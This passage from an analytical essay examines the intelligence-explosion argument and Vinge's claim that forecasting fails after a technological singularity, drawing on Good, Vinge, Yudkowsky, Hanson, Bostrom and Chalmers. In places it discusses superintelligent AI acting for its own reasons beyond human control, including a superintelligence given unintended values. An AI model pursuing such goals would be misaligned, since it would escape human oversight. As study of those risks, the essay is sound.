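# The intelligence explosion and the claim that old models of the world fail after a technological singularity

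## What the two claims say

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI systems build better AI systems. The British statistician I. J. Good stated the idea in its usual form in 1965. A technological singularity, as the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the term, is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which older models of the world stop working. Although writers often treat the two phrases as synonyms, Good described a process in which research feeds on its own results, and Vinge added a claim about knowledge, here called the unpredictability claim: people living before the event can foresee little or nothing of what comes after it. The strong form of this claim is that nobody can forecast the world after superintelligence, and the mild form is that such forecasting is much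 harder than forecasting past change was.

Superintelligence here means a system that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is the repeated use of AI systems to build more capable successors, with or without human help. It need not amount to an intelligence explosion. A company that used each year's model to write part of the code for the next would be practising recursive self-improvement even if progress did not speed up.

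### Good's argument

Good (1959) came close to the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, writing that a good enough machine could start designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Whether that led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

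The well-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. It runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
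4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first two steps are a definition and a fact about engineers. Step 3 is also fairly safe. People would design the first ultraintelligent machine, and it would be a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their work unless that work is already at some limit. The problem is step 4. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come, but the only reason he gave in that passage was that the loop exists.

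A loop can level off if the gains keep shrinking. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the next gain is 5 per cent, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and so on by halves. The improvements never stop, yet capability levels off about 21 per cent above the first machine. With a steady gain of 10 per cent per round, capability passes a thousand times its starting level after 73 rounds. How soon that happens depends on the generation time, meaning how long one round takes. The 73 rounds take less than a year and a half if each lasts a week, but almost a century and a half if each lasts two years. Good's argument establishes that a loop could exist, but the size of the gains and the length of the rounds have to be measured.

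Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Ultraintelligent machines would then design its successors, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was admitting ignorance about engineering, which is a much weaker claim than that the world as a whole becomes impossible to forecast. Step 5 is itself a forecast about that world.

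### Von Neumann's remark and Vinge's singularity

The word "singularity" has a separate history. Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote *John von Neumann 1903-1957* in memory of his friend and fellow mathematician, one of the founders of game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue.

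Ulam's report consists of that one sentence. It comes just after von Neumann's worry that later generations might stop valuing abstract science, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. Ulam left it unclear whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Both men were mathematicians and would have known this, but it is a guess that they had it in mind.

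In the 2003 interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge told Blaschke that he first used the term in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He put it into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage in its entry *Singularity*. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached a point as "impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. He added that the prospect already haunted writers like himself, who could no longer extrapolate realistically to a far future. In a later account, quoted in the same entry, Vinge said he understood von Neumann to mean that technological progress itself would become too advanced to know. Vinge himself thought the future would be unknowable because technology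 would produce something smarter than people, so that "the creative impetus would not be from us".

Vinge argued the case at length at a NASA symposium ten years later. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Any one of these would be enough, so a drug that made people much more intelligent would bring on Vinge's singularity without any machine of the kind Good described.

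Vinge argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will probably include the creation of still greater intelligences in even less time. He supported this with an analogy to evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can work through "what if" questions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speed would gain a similar advantage over people. The analogy makes very rapid progress plausible, but it gives no rate, and it assumes that progress is limited by thinking rather than by building or testing. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

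Vinge quoted Good's passage and credited him with capturing the essence of the "runaway". But he complained that Good had stopped short of its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would not be anyone's tool. Vinge also claimed, as Good had not, that at the singularity "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". A slightly different version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), has "our old models". The word "old" leaves room for new models that work, but one adjective is weak evidence that Vinge meant this.

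### What Vinge meant by the word

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described a singularity in mathematics as a place where "some regularity property is lost", and added that nothing there need become infinite. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly. Many readers connect "singularity" more narrowly with infinity. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* explains the mathematical term as a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving useful results.

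The absolute value of *x*, written |*x*|, shows the difference. It is the size of a number without its sign, and its graph is a V with the corner at zero. The graph has no gap or infinite value there, but its slope jumps from −1 to +1. Someone who had seen only the left-hand side would fit a straight line to it perfectly, extend the line, and predict −3 at *x* = 3, where the true value is +3. Nothing in the fit would have revealed the error. Vinge's word "singularity" covers this sort of failure, so pointing out that no real quantity can grow without limit is not enough to refute him.

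Vinge was less consistent about how much predictability disappears. When Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, asked him about functions that go infinite, he replied that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". After a group of critics had gone through his essay, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, reduced his position to two statements: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The 2005 talk has similar wording. But Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, called events after the singularity as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm", and concluded that long-term thinking becomes impractical in such a future. He gave the mild form of the claim when critics pressed him, which is some reason to take it as his considered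 view, but he never gave up the strong form.

Some critics preferred the word "horizon" to "singularity", since a horizon recedes as one walks towards it. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, agreed that "horizon" would be the right word for a person who became greater than human. He kept "singularity" because he expected a change too large for the ordinary flexibility of the human mind, and because he doubted that the enhanced person would still be the same person. The unpredictability claim therefore concerns people as they are now.

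### Pulling the claims apart

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" had several meanings. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one. The table is based on Yudkowsky (2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
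| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | To know what a superhuman mind would do, one must be at least as intelligent, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, and technology that improves intelligence closes the loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

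Good's fourth step omits the condition that each improvement must lead to more than one further improvement. Yudkowsky took this condition from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction grows only if each fission sets off more than one other.

His main point was that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Someone who extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 is forecasting a future that is unpredictable under the strong event-horizon claim. The forecast also conflicts with the strong explosion claim, because designers who think at the speed of transistors would not keep to a curve set by human engineers. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims conflict with each other too. If the future after superhuman intelligence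 is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can justifiably predict that it contains a rapid climb to the limits of physics.

The 1998 debate had produced similar distinctions. The economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's concept, and thirteen did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, thought that "singularity" stood for at least three separate things. *Verticality* is a time when technology develops extremely fast, *Superintelligence* is the creation of superhuman AI, and *Unpredictability* is a time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom doubted Unpredictability even assuming the other two were true. He also pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world afterwards, nobody has a reason to try to make that world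 better.

Vinge answered that Verticality was to him "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. In his message *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson objected that the whole dispute was about timing, since most people would grant that such changes are possible over a billion years. Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson thought this claim needed its own analysis.

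An imaginary laboratory shows that Bostrom's three claims are independent. It builds a system that outdoes every human researcher, but each new idea needs a ten-year trial before anyone can use it. Superintelligence is then true, but Verticality is false because technology advances too slowly. If the trials take minutes instead, technology advances very quickly and both claims are true. Unpredictability is still false if the system reliably pursues one known aim, such as the cheapest possible electricity. Outsiders could not guess how its power stations would work, but they could forecast the price of electricity.

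In the next case, the system is only as able as a good human researcher, but the laboratory runs a billion copies. Progress could still be very fast. Sandberg (2009), in a review of models of the singularity, concluded that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental capital can be copied. In the last case, the system is mediocre and technology advances slowly, but the system's release sets off a political crisis whose outcome any small event could change. Only the claim of unpredictability is then true, at least for politics. In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the name "singular points" for such cases, where prediction fails without any superhuman mind being involved. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his examples, including a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside and a spark that sets a forest on fire.

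It follows that evidence for an intelligence explosion, however good, does not carry over to the unpredictability claim.

### Four ways a model can fail

Vinge wrote of discarding models without saying how they would go wrong. There are at least four ways, and they call for different evidence.

If a quantity's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, the equation for its growth gives an infinite value at a finite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No real stock of people, goods or computing power can become infinite, so something the equation omits, such as limits on energy or the time that experiments take, must slow the growth earlier. The equation therefore stops applying by that date at the latest, but what happens instead can't be inferred from the infinite value. The relevant evidence is the growth equations, the data behind them and the physical limits they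 omit.

Relations fitted to past data can also stop holding. Economists call a change in the process that produces the data a structural break. Suppose the number of patents in a country has long risen with the number of engineers. If AI systems take over the engineering, the number of engineers will no longer predict patents well, even though nothing has become infinite or mysterious. An economist could fit a new relation once enough new data had come in, perhaps using computing power instead of the number of engineers. History is the most useful evidence on this kind of failure, especially long records of population and output and what happened to older relations in the industrial revolution. Economic theory helps identify which relations depend on people doing the work.

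A model can also fail because it leaves out the actors who now matter. A model of an economy contains households, firms and a government. If AI systems came to make many of the important decisions for reasons of their own, the model would go wrong however well it had fitted the past. Vinge's remark about the creative impetus concerns this kind of failure. To repair the model, someone would need a theory of what the new actors want and can do, and the strong unpredictability claim amounts to denying that people could ever supply one. The relevant evidence is how well less capable minds predict more capable ones, and whether people writing scenarios and fiction about superintelligence have managed to include anything definite.

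Even a correct model can be of little use if its data go out of date too quickly. A 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, describes the singularity as a time of change so fast "that the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". If a finance ministry had a perfect model but needed three months to gather its figures, they would be about 1 per cent out of date on arrival in an economy that doubles every twenty years. They would be wrong by a factor of eight if the economy doubled every month. Faster measurement would solve this problem, and AI systems might provide it. The relevant evidence is the measured pace of AI research and the record of past short-range and long-range forecasts.

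*The Singularity*, Brand's chapter in a 1999 book on long-term thinking, quotes Vinge's novel *Across Realtime*, which defines a singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Forecasters have seen extrapolation fail and needed new models before. The novel adds that the new models are "beyond our intelligence", and only this addition means that forecasters could not replace the failed models with ones that work.

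### Takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Its two dimensions are speed, which is how long the transition takes, and smoothness, which is how closely progress during that time follows the earlier trend.

Vinge's terms combined the two claims. In the 2005 talk, he called a takeoff soft if it lasts years, perhaps with its beginning and end in dispute. A hard takeoff would last a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", and come without obvious precursors. Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05* (April 2005) gives the duration as a few days or a few hours. He also allowed for no takeoff at all. In 1998 he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, followed by a future in which people never learn to manage software of the necessary complexity.

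Short duration and lack of warning can occur separately. Suppose AI performance doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. This takeoff is fast and continuous. It is over within two years, but anyone who plotted the points could have seen it coming. Extrapolation still works, though a ministry with three-month-old figures would have almost no time to act on it. Now suppose one discovery puts a system ten years ahead of the trend overnight, after which progress resumes at its old pace and takes another thirty years to reach superintelligence. This takeoff is slow but discontinuous, meaning that it includes a jump well above the earlier trend. The jump immediately invalidates the fitted trend, but forecasters then have three decades to fit a new one.

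## Can people predict minds more capable than their own?

Forecasters can recover from a jump in a trend if they have time to fit a new one. Vinge expected worse, because he thought the minds running the world after the singularity would be beyond human understanding. Hanson (1998) pointed out in *Re: The Singularity* that forecasting gets harder as the time between the forecast and the event grows, whatever the dates. Anyone who believes in a special barrier must therefore show that some date in between adds a difficulty of its own.

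### The goldfish and the fast dog

Vinge liked to compare Mark Twain with a goldfish, as in a passage reprinted in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (More, 2024). If someone brought Twain forward to 1997, they could explain to him in a day or two how the world worked. A goldfish given the same lessons would be "permanently clueless". Vinge thought that people can come to understand the changes ordinary technical progress brings, as Twain could, but that after the singularity they would understand no more than the goldfish.

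Twain and the goldfish illustrate two different gaps, since Twain lacks information and the goldfish lacks the capacity to use it. But the analogy gives no reason to think that the gap between people and superintelligence would be like the goldfish's. It also conflates understanding an explanation of events with predicting them. Twain could have understood an account of the events of 1997, but he could not have forecast them. Conversely, a cat can predict dinner from the sound of a tin without knowing anything about wages or supermarkets.

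Vinge's 1993 essay distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" was his term for a human-like mind that runs very fast. He imagined one that thinks a million times faster than its keepers, so that it lives through about 2,700 years in one of their days. He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog whose thoughts were enormously speeded up would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life. Vinge said he could not describe strong superhumanity precisely, but he expected such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand.

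The goldfish analogy depends on strong superhumanity. In the weak model, a fast human-like mind would think too fast for observers to keep up, but they could follow its reasoning afterwards if it kept notes. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak model, and that the best guesses about the later world would come from thinking about the strong one. He therefore considered some guesses better than others, even in the essay that describes science-fiction writers facing "an opaque wall across the future".

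### Is there a threshold above language?

In the 1998 exchange he organised, Hanson doubted that smarter minds would quickly build still smarter ones, because of diminishing returns. He also disputed the assumption apparently behind Vinge's goldfish comparison, that all creatures sit on one line of intelligence and none can understand anything far above it. Hanson replied that theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish general systems, which can express and compute a very wide range of things, from far more restricted ones. Goldfish don't understand people because they seem to have no abstract thought at all. People do have it, so the failure of goldfish is poor evidence that people couldn't understand much smarter minds.

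On this view, how well one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. Hanson pointed out that even some very stupid computer programs could understand most things if someone explained them in enough detail. He accepted that the best understanding of future minds might need new concepts, but he saw little reason why people couldn't learn or invent them. He also noted that groups already understand and manage systems too complex for any one member.

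Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made the more radical argument that many people can act as universal computers, able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A superintelligence would then differ from a person as a large computer differs from a small one. This may be right in principle, but it is little help to a forecaster. If a system performs 10¹⁵ elementary steps a second, a person checking one step a second would need about 32 million years to follow one second of its work. To do better, people would need concepts that summarise what the system is doing, and the dispute is over whether they could find such concepts.

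Explanation could not have closed at least one gap between minds. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, Brad Templeton argues that nobody could have made pre-verbal proto-humans see the beauty of a poem, however long they tried. Vinge can cite this as a precedent, but it is the same gap that Hanson described, between creatures with general language and creatures without it. Vinge has to show that there is a second threshold, above language, and neither the goldfish nor the proto-human is evidence of one. In his reply to Hanson, he conceded that he had no decisive counterargument and offered some grounds for an intuition.

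Later writers have continued to attack the idea of a single ranking. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* proposes a nonlinear model, in which even the most capable AI systems sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. A system may fail in this way and still have outstanding general intelligence, or get an excellent score on an IQ test without having broad abilities. In a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker denied that there is any coherent concept of superintelligence. Aaronson defended the concept with reservations, saying he could not define it but could think of feats that would convince him.

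If minds can't be ranked on a single scale, the goldfish analogy rests on a false premise. But people judge how hard a task is from experience with other people, so a mind with unusual strengths and failures would often surprise them. This objection to Vinge's argument is therefore also a reason to accept the mild form of his conclusion.

### Predicting a few things that matter

The programmer Hal Finney thought that the comparison with simpler animals, done properly, suggests that people might predict some simple things about posthumans, the greater-than-human beings of Vinge's future, without coming close to understanding their thoughts. Insects don't understand humans, and probably don't understand anything, but their behaviour fits their surroundings, which amounts to a crude model of the world. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, some of whom would try to catch it. Lice,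 fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived around humans. On the few matters that their models cover, insects predict people reasonably well.

One reliable prediction, even a coarse one, is enough to refute the claim that everything beyond the singularity is unknowable. But the argument is much weaker as reassurance. Natural selection shaped how butterflies respond to large animals long before people existed, and the same response works with people because they are large animals too. Natural selection had not prepared moths for electric lamps or mosquitoes for insecticide. Finney's examples also come from species that survived. The dodo had no fear of large animals, and it died out within about a century of the first Dutch landings on Mauritius.

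The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people can predict an event to some extent if they have grounds for giving different futures different probabilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving that outcome a very high probability. By this standard, ruling out some futures also counts as a prediction.

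Physics rules out quite a few technologies. Special relativity implies that a device for sending signals faster than light could also send them into the past, so very probably no such device can exist, whoever designs it. In 1982, physicists noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof used only facts available since the 1920s. People can thus discover limits on a technology without knowing what the technology will be. Nielsen also cited Succinct Circuit Value, the computer science problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. As the descriptions get longer, any conventional program soon takes impractically long to solve the problem, however clever the programmer.

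The research group AI Impacts has since made a similar case from chaos theory. When a pinball bounces between disks, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with each collision. After twelve collisions it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom becomes a couple of centimetres, about as large as the disks. Nobody can measure the starting position more finely than the size of an atom, so no intelligence can predict the ball's path beyond about twelve bounces. Even when a superintelligence can't predict a system, it could sometimes change the system to control the outcome, for example by rebuilding the table so that the ball always ends in the same hole.

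Vinge had suggested that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear exceptions. Still, very little of what people want to know about the future depends on whether quantum states can be copied. Nielsen said that such constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

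Another reason for his doubt was that superintelligent machines might not take over everything people care about. Humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth because they mostly need different things. If the machines occupied a niche that people don't, human affairs elsewhere could remain as predictable as before. This scenario requires that the machines have little use for the resources people rely on, so the forecast depends on the machines' goals.

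### Goals as a guide to outcomes

In a comment in the same exchange, Bostrom based his predictions on the goals of superintelligences. He argued that people will create or become the first superintelligences, and so should be able to influence their values. He also argued that superintelligences will keep their most fundamental values, since he saw no reason why a being should turn to some "worthy" purpose merely because it had become intelligent enough. Their technology will be powerful enough to make the world conform to those values, so the world should move towards a state that contains as much as possible of whatever those values favour.

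He named this the track hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, there are fairly few tracks, one for each value that many of the most influential people might plausibly hold when the first superintelligence arrives. Once events are on a track, they continue to its end. To forecast that end, people need to know the creators' values but don't have to reconstruct the superintelligence's reasoning.

Even a correct forecast of this kind might leave out most of what people want to know. If the value is pleasure, it could be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most of it, and harder still to imagine living there. Bostrom also allowed that a serious mistake might give a superintelligence values that nobody intended, such as the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible. The hypothesis would then still imply that the world ends up in an extreme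 state, but people could no longer use the creators' values to predict which one.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an observer has a 60 per cent chance of identifying the creators' values, the creators have a 50 per cent chance of building them in correctly, and those values have a 50 per cent chance of prevailing over rivals. The observer will then predict the right future for the right reasons 15 per cent of the time. That is a poor forecast, but it is 150 times more likely to be right than a random choice among a thousand futures.

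Bostrom also expected that the superintelligence, whatever its values, would spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, presumably because more matter and energy would help with almost any goal. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, had already objected to a similar attempt by Hanson to derive posthuman behaviour mathematically. He found the assumptions about a superintelligence's structure and motives reasonable but unsupported. The same objection applies to Bostrom's forecast, because a system content with one star would not expand.

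Vinge told Kelly that alien civilisations might have become too weird for anyone to interact with, which would explain why people have found none. Bostrom disagreed because he expected advanced civilisations to spread. The failure to find aliens doesn't settle the matter, since it may be that no superintelligence has ever arisen within view, or that some have and they don't expand.

Bostrom's best-known objection is that total unpredictability would leave nobody a reason to steer the transition. That is an unwelcome consequence of the strong claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, because the world may be impossible to steer. Vinge, however, did not accept this consequence. In 1993 he compared people to someone about to start an avalanche, who can choose the initial push even if it isn't clear which push is right. Replying to the commentators five years later, he wrote that if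 the takeoff was soft, speculation about superhumans would be a matter of life and death. Neither remark makes sense if nobody can foresee anything about the effects of their choices.

### How far Vinge gave way

In the same reply, Vinge defended only the mild form of the unpredictability claim. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he noted that Vinge still liked to use the word. Hanson had little objection to "qualitatively less understandable", and turned to the question of timing.

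But Vinge wrote that his intuition still supported the strong form, although over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He found superhumans more intelligible when he considered that the self-aware part of such a mind might be no bigger than a human's. In an interview reprinted by More, he pointed out that the self-aware part of a person is probably also a small part of what goes on inside. A superhuman with a mind like this would have extraordinarily good intuition, produced by a vast amount of unconscious work. People might understand its decisions the way patients understand an experienced doctor's hunch, knowing the doctor's aim and decision but not where the hunch came from.

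Vinge later sounded less accommodating. In 2003 he told Blaschke that the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable" to anyone living before it. In a 2008 interview, published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he said he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people, and he repeated the goldfish comparison. He added that this might not matter if people became smarter along the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him the same in 1982, saying that he intended to "ride that curve" and would find the transition smooth and perfectly clear. Moravec may have been right about enhanced people, but Vinge's claim is about people as they are now.

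### Predicting the result without the moves

In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky refused to describe life after the singularity because he thought the question rested on assumptions that would no longer hold. He later worked out an account of what people can know about smarter minds, and illustrated it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains, a person who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So people who write a program that plays better than they do cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help. Yet the stronger they believe the program to be, the more confident they are that it will win.

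Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the uncertainty people have about what a sufficiently intelligent program will do. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, they become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead. This definition is incompatible with the strong claim, which Vinge sometimes made, that old models of the world fail after a technological singularity.

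The Elo rating system, which chess organisations use, puts numbers on the second half of this. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For equal players, *D* is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points it is about 0.99. The weaker player can't name the moves that will produce this result, and someone who had never learned the rules of chess could make the same forecast from the two ratings.

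An opponent's moves can be hard to guess without the result being predictable. The explainer *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes a hypothetical opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable. Those moves may be as hard to guess as a champion's, but there is no reason to expect them to work surprisingly well, so either player could win. Against a champion, the weaker player expects each surprising move to have a good reason behind it.

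A strong player's moves can be partly predicted. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2024) describes a model that gives every legal move a probability, based on how highly strong chess programs value it. If an observer could name each move correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the guesses were independent, the chance of getting forty in a row right would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. A player who followed the observer's guesses would also play about four wrong guesses in forty moves, and one bad mistake can lose the game against a strong opponent. Vinge's Principle therefore rules out perfect prediction of a better player, but it allows a lot of partial prediction.

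### Where the chess case stops

People can forecast that Deep Blue will win only if they know that it is trying to win. If its programmers had secretly built it to get both its knights to the edge of the board, a stronger version would be more likely to get them there, but observers who assumed that it was playing to win would be confidently wrong. Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty says that people who found a giant, very well-designed alien machine might infer that its builders were superhumanly intelligent, even without knowing their goal. That may well be true, but people would also need to know the goal to forecast what the builders would do next, and the chess example doesn't show how to find it.

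In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable if its options are too many or too strange for an observer to hold in mind. To a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the wider world, since the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock the pieces over. Chess also has rules that both sides know, whereas a superintelligence acting in the wider world would have no agreed list of legal moves.

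Even when people know a superintelligence's goal, it matters whether they can predict how it will reach that goal, because its methods can have side effects. In chess only the result matters, so a player who can predict the result has predicted everything important. But suppose a city asks a superintelligence to end road deaths. People could predict with some confidence that road deaths will fall, but not whether the system would redesign the brakes on every car or make it impossible to drive. Residents would care a great deal about the difference.

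Ratings, too, come from past games. The figure of 0.91 is meaningful because both players have a record, and the first superintelligence would have no record in most of the things it might do. People would have to infer its ability from its results on other tasks, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against.

Greater skill decides chess games more reliably than it decides many other contests. *Playing in the dark* offers the Vietnam War as a counterexample. President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, brought in a group of brilliant young analysts, the "Whiz Kids". The records show that they reasoned carefully at every step, but the outcome was a catastrophe, and they had no reliable way to measure their progress. The case is suggestive at best, because the analysts' advantage in intelligence, if they had one, was tiny compared with the one Vinge imagined.

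The Elo formula can represent such contests if a larger number replaces the 400 under *D*. With 4,000, skill counts for a tenth as much, and a 400-point advantage gives an expected score of only 0.56. The weaker side could then predict neither the moves nor the result. How well people can forecast a superintelligence's success therefore depends on the task. They should do best where they know the goal and skill decides the outcome, as with a system that reliably pursues cheaper electricity, and worst in politics, particularly if several superintelligences with different goals are competing.

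## What growth equations say, and where they stop applying

Good argued that a machine better than its designers would set off an explosion, but he did not say how much better each successor had to be. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, rebuilt the argument from premises that an opponent can accept or deny one at a time. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

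1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument is meant to hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his claims about timing are much weaker than Vinge's.

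Premise 2 depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers pointed out that biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent either. But engineers can usually improve programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution once they work at all.

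Premise 3 is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers based it on his "proportionality thesis" that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, then 49 rounds are enough to reach AI++. The thesis therefore has to hold only for one line of machines over a few dozen rounds.

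Chalmers thought the most promising way to oppose the argument was to deny this thesis. The gains might shrink with each round, as in the earlier example of a loop that levels off. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to a journal symposium on the paper, he expressed mild disappointment that none of the commentators had concentrated on the thesis.

### When the easy improvements run out

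Hanson raised diminishing returns as an objection to Vinge in 1998. The philosopher David Thorstad develops the objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) by comparing research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and bite at anything. Later the angler waits hours or days for each one. Research often gets harder in the same way. For every billion dollars of research spending, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen.

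Chalmers had offered some evidence on the other side. He argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the very start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy improvements. He adds that the example concerns Turing's talent for design, and that many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent without having that talent. Both replies seem right, so the Turing example gives little reason to expect large gains in the fortieth round of improvement.

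But the objection leaves out growth in research effort. Moore's law continued through the eighteen-fold fall in productivity because companies put vastly more people and money into chip research. Thorstad correctly says that ideas get harder to find whoever is looking, so AI researchers would face the same problem as human ones. However, each improvement in AI could also add more researchers, and the outcome depends on whether their number grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty.

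### The standard model

Economists have an equation for this contest, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe growth in technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI software. Let *A* be the quality of the software and *E* the effective amount of research labour. Then *A* grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

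The exponent λ (lambda) gives the returns to adding researchers. Doubling *E* multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, so if λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A fixed research team would improve the software by the same percentage every year if β = 0, but by the same absolute amount if β = 1, which is a shrinking percentage.

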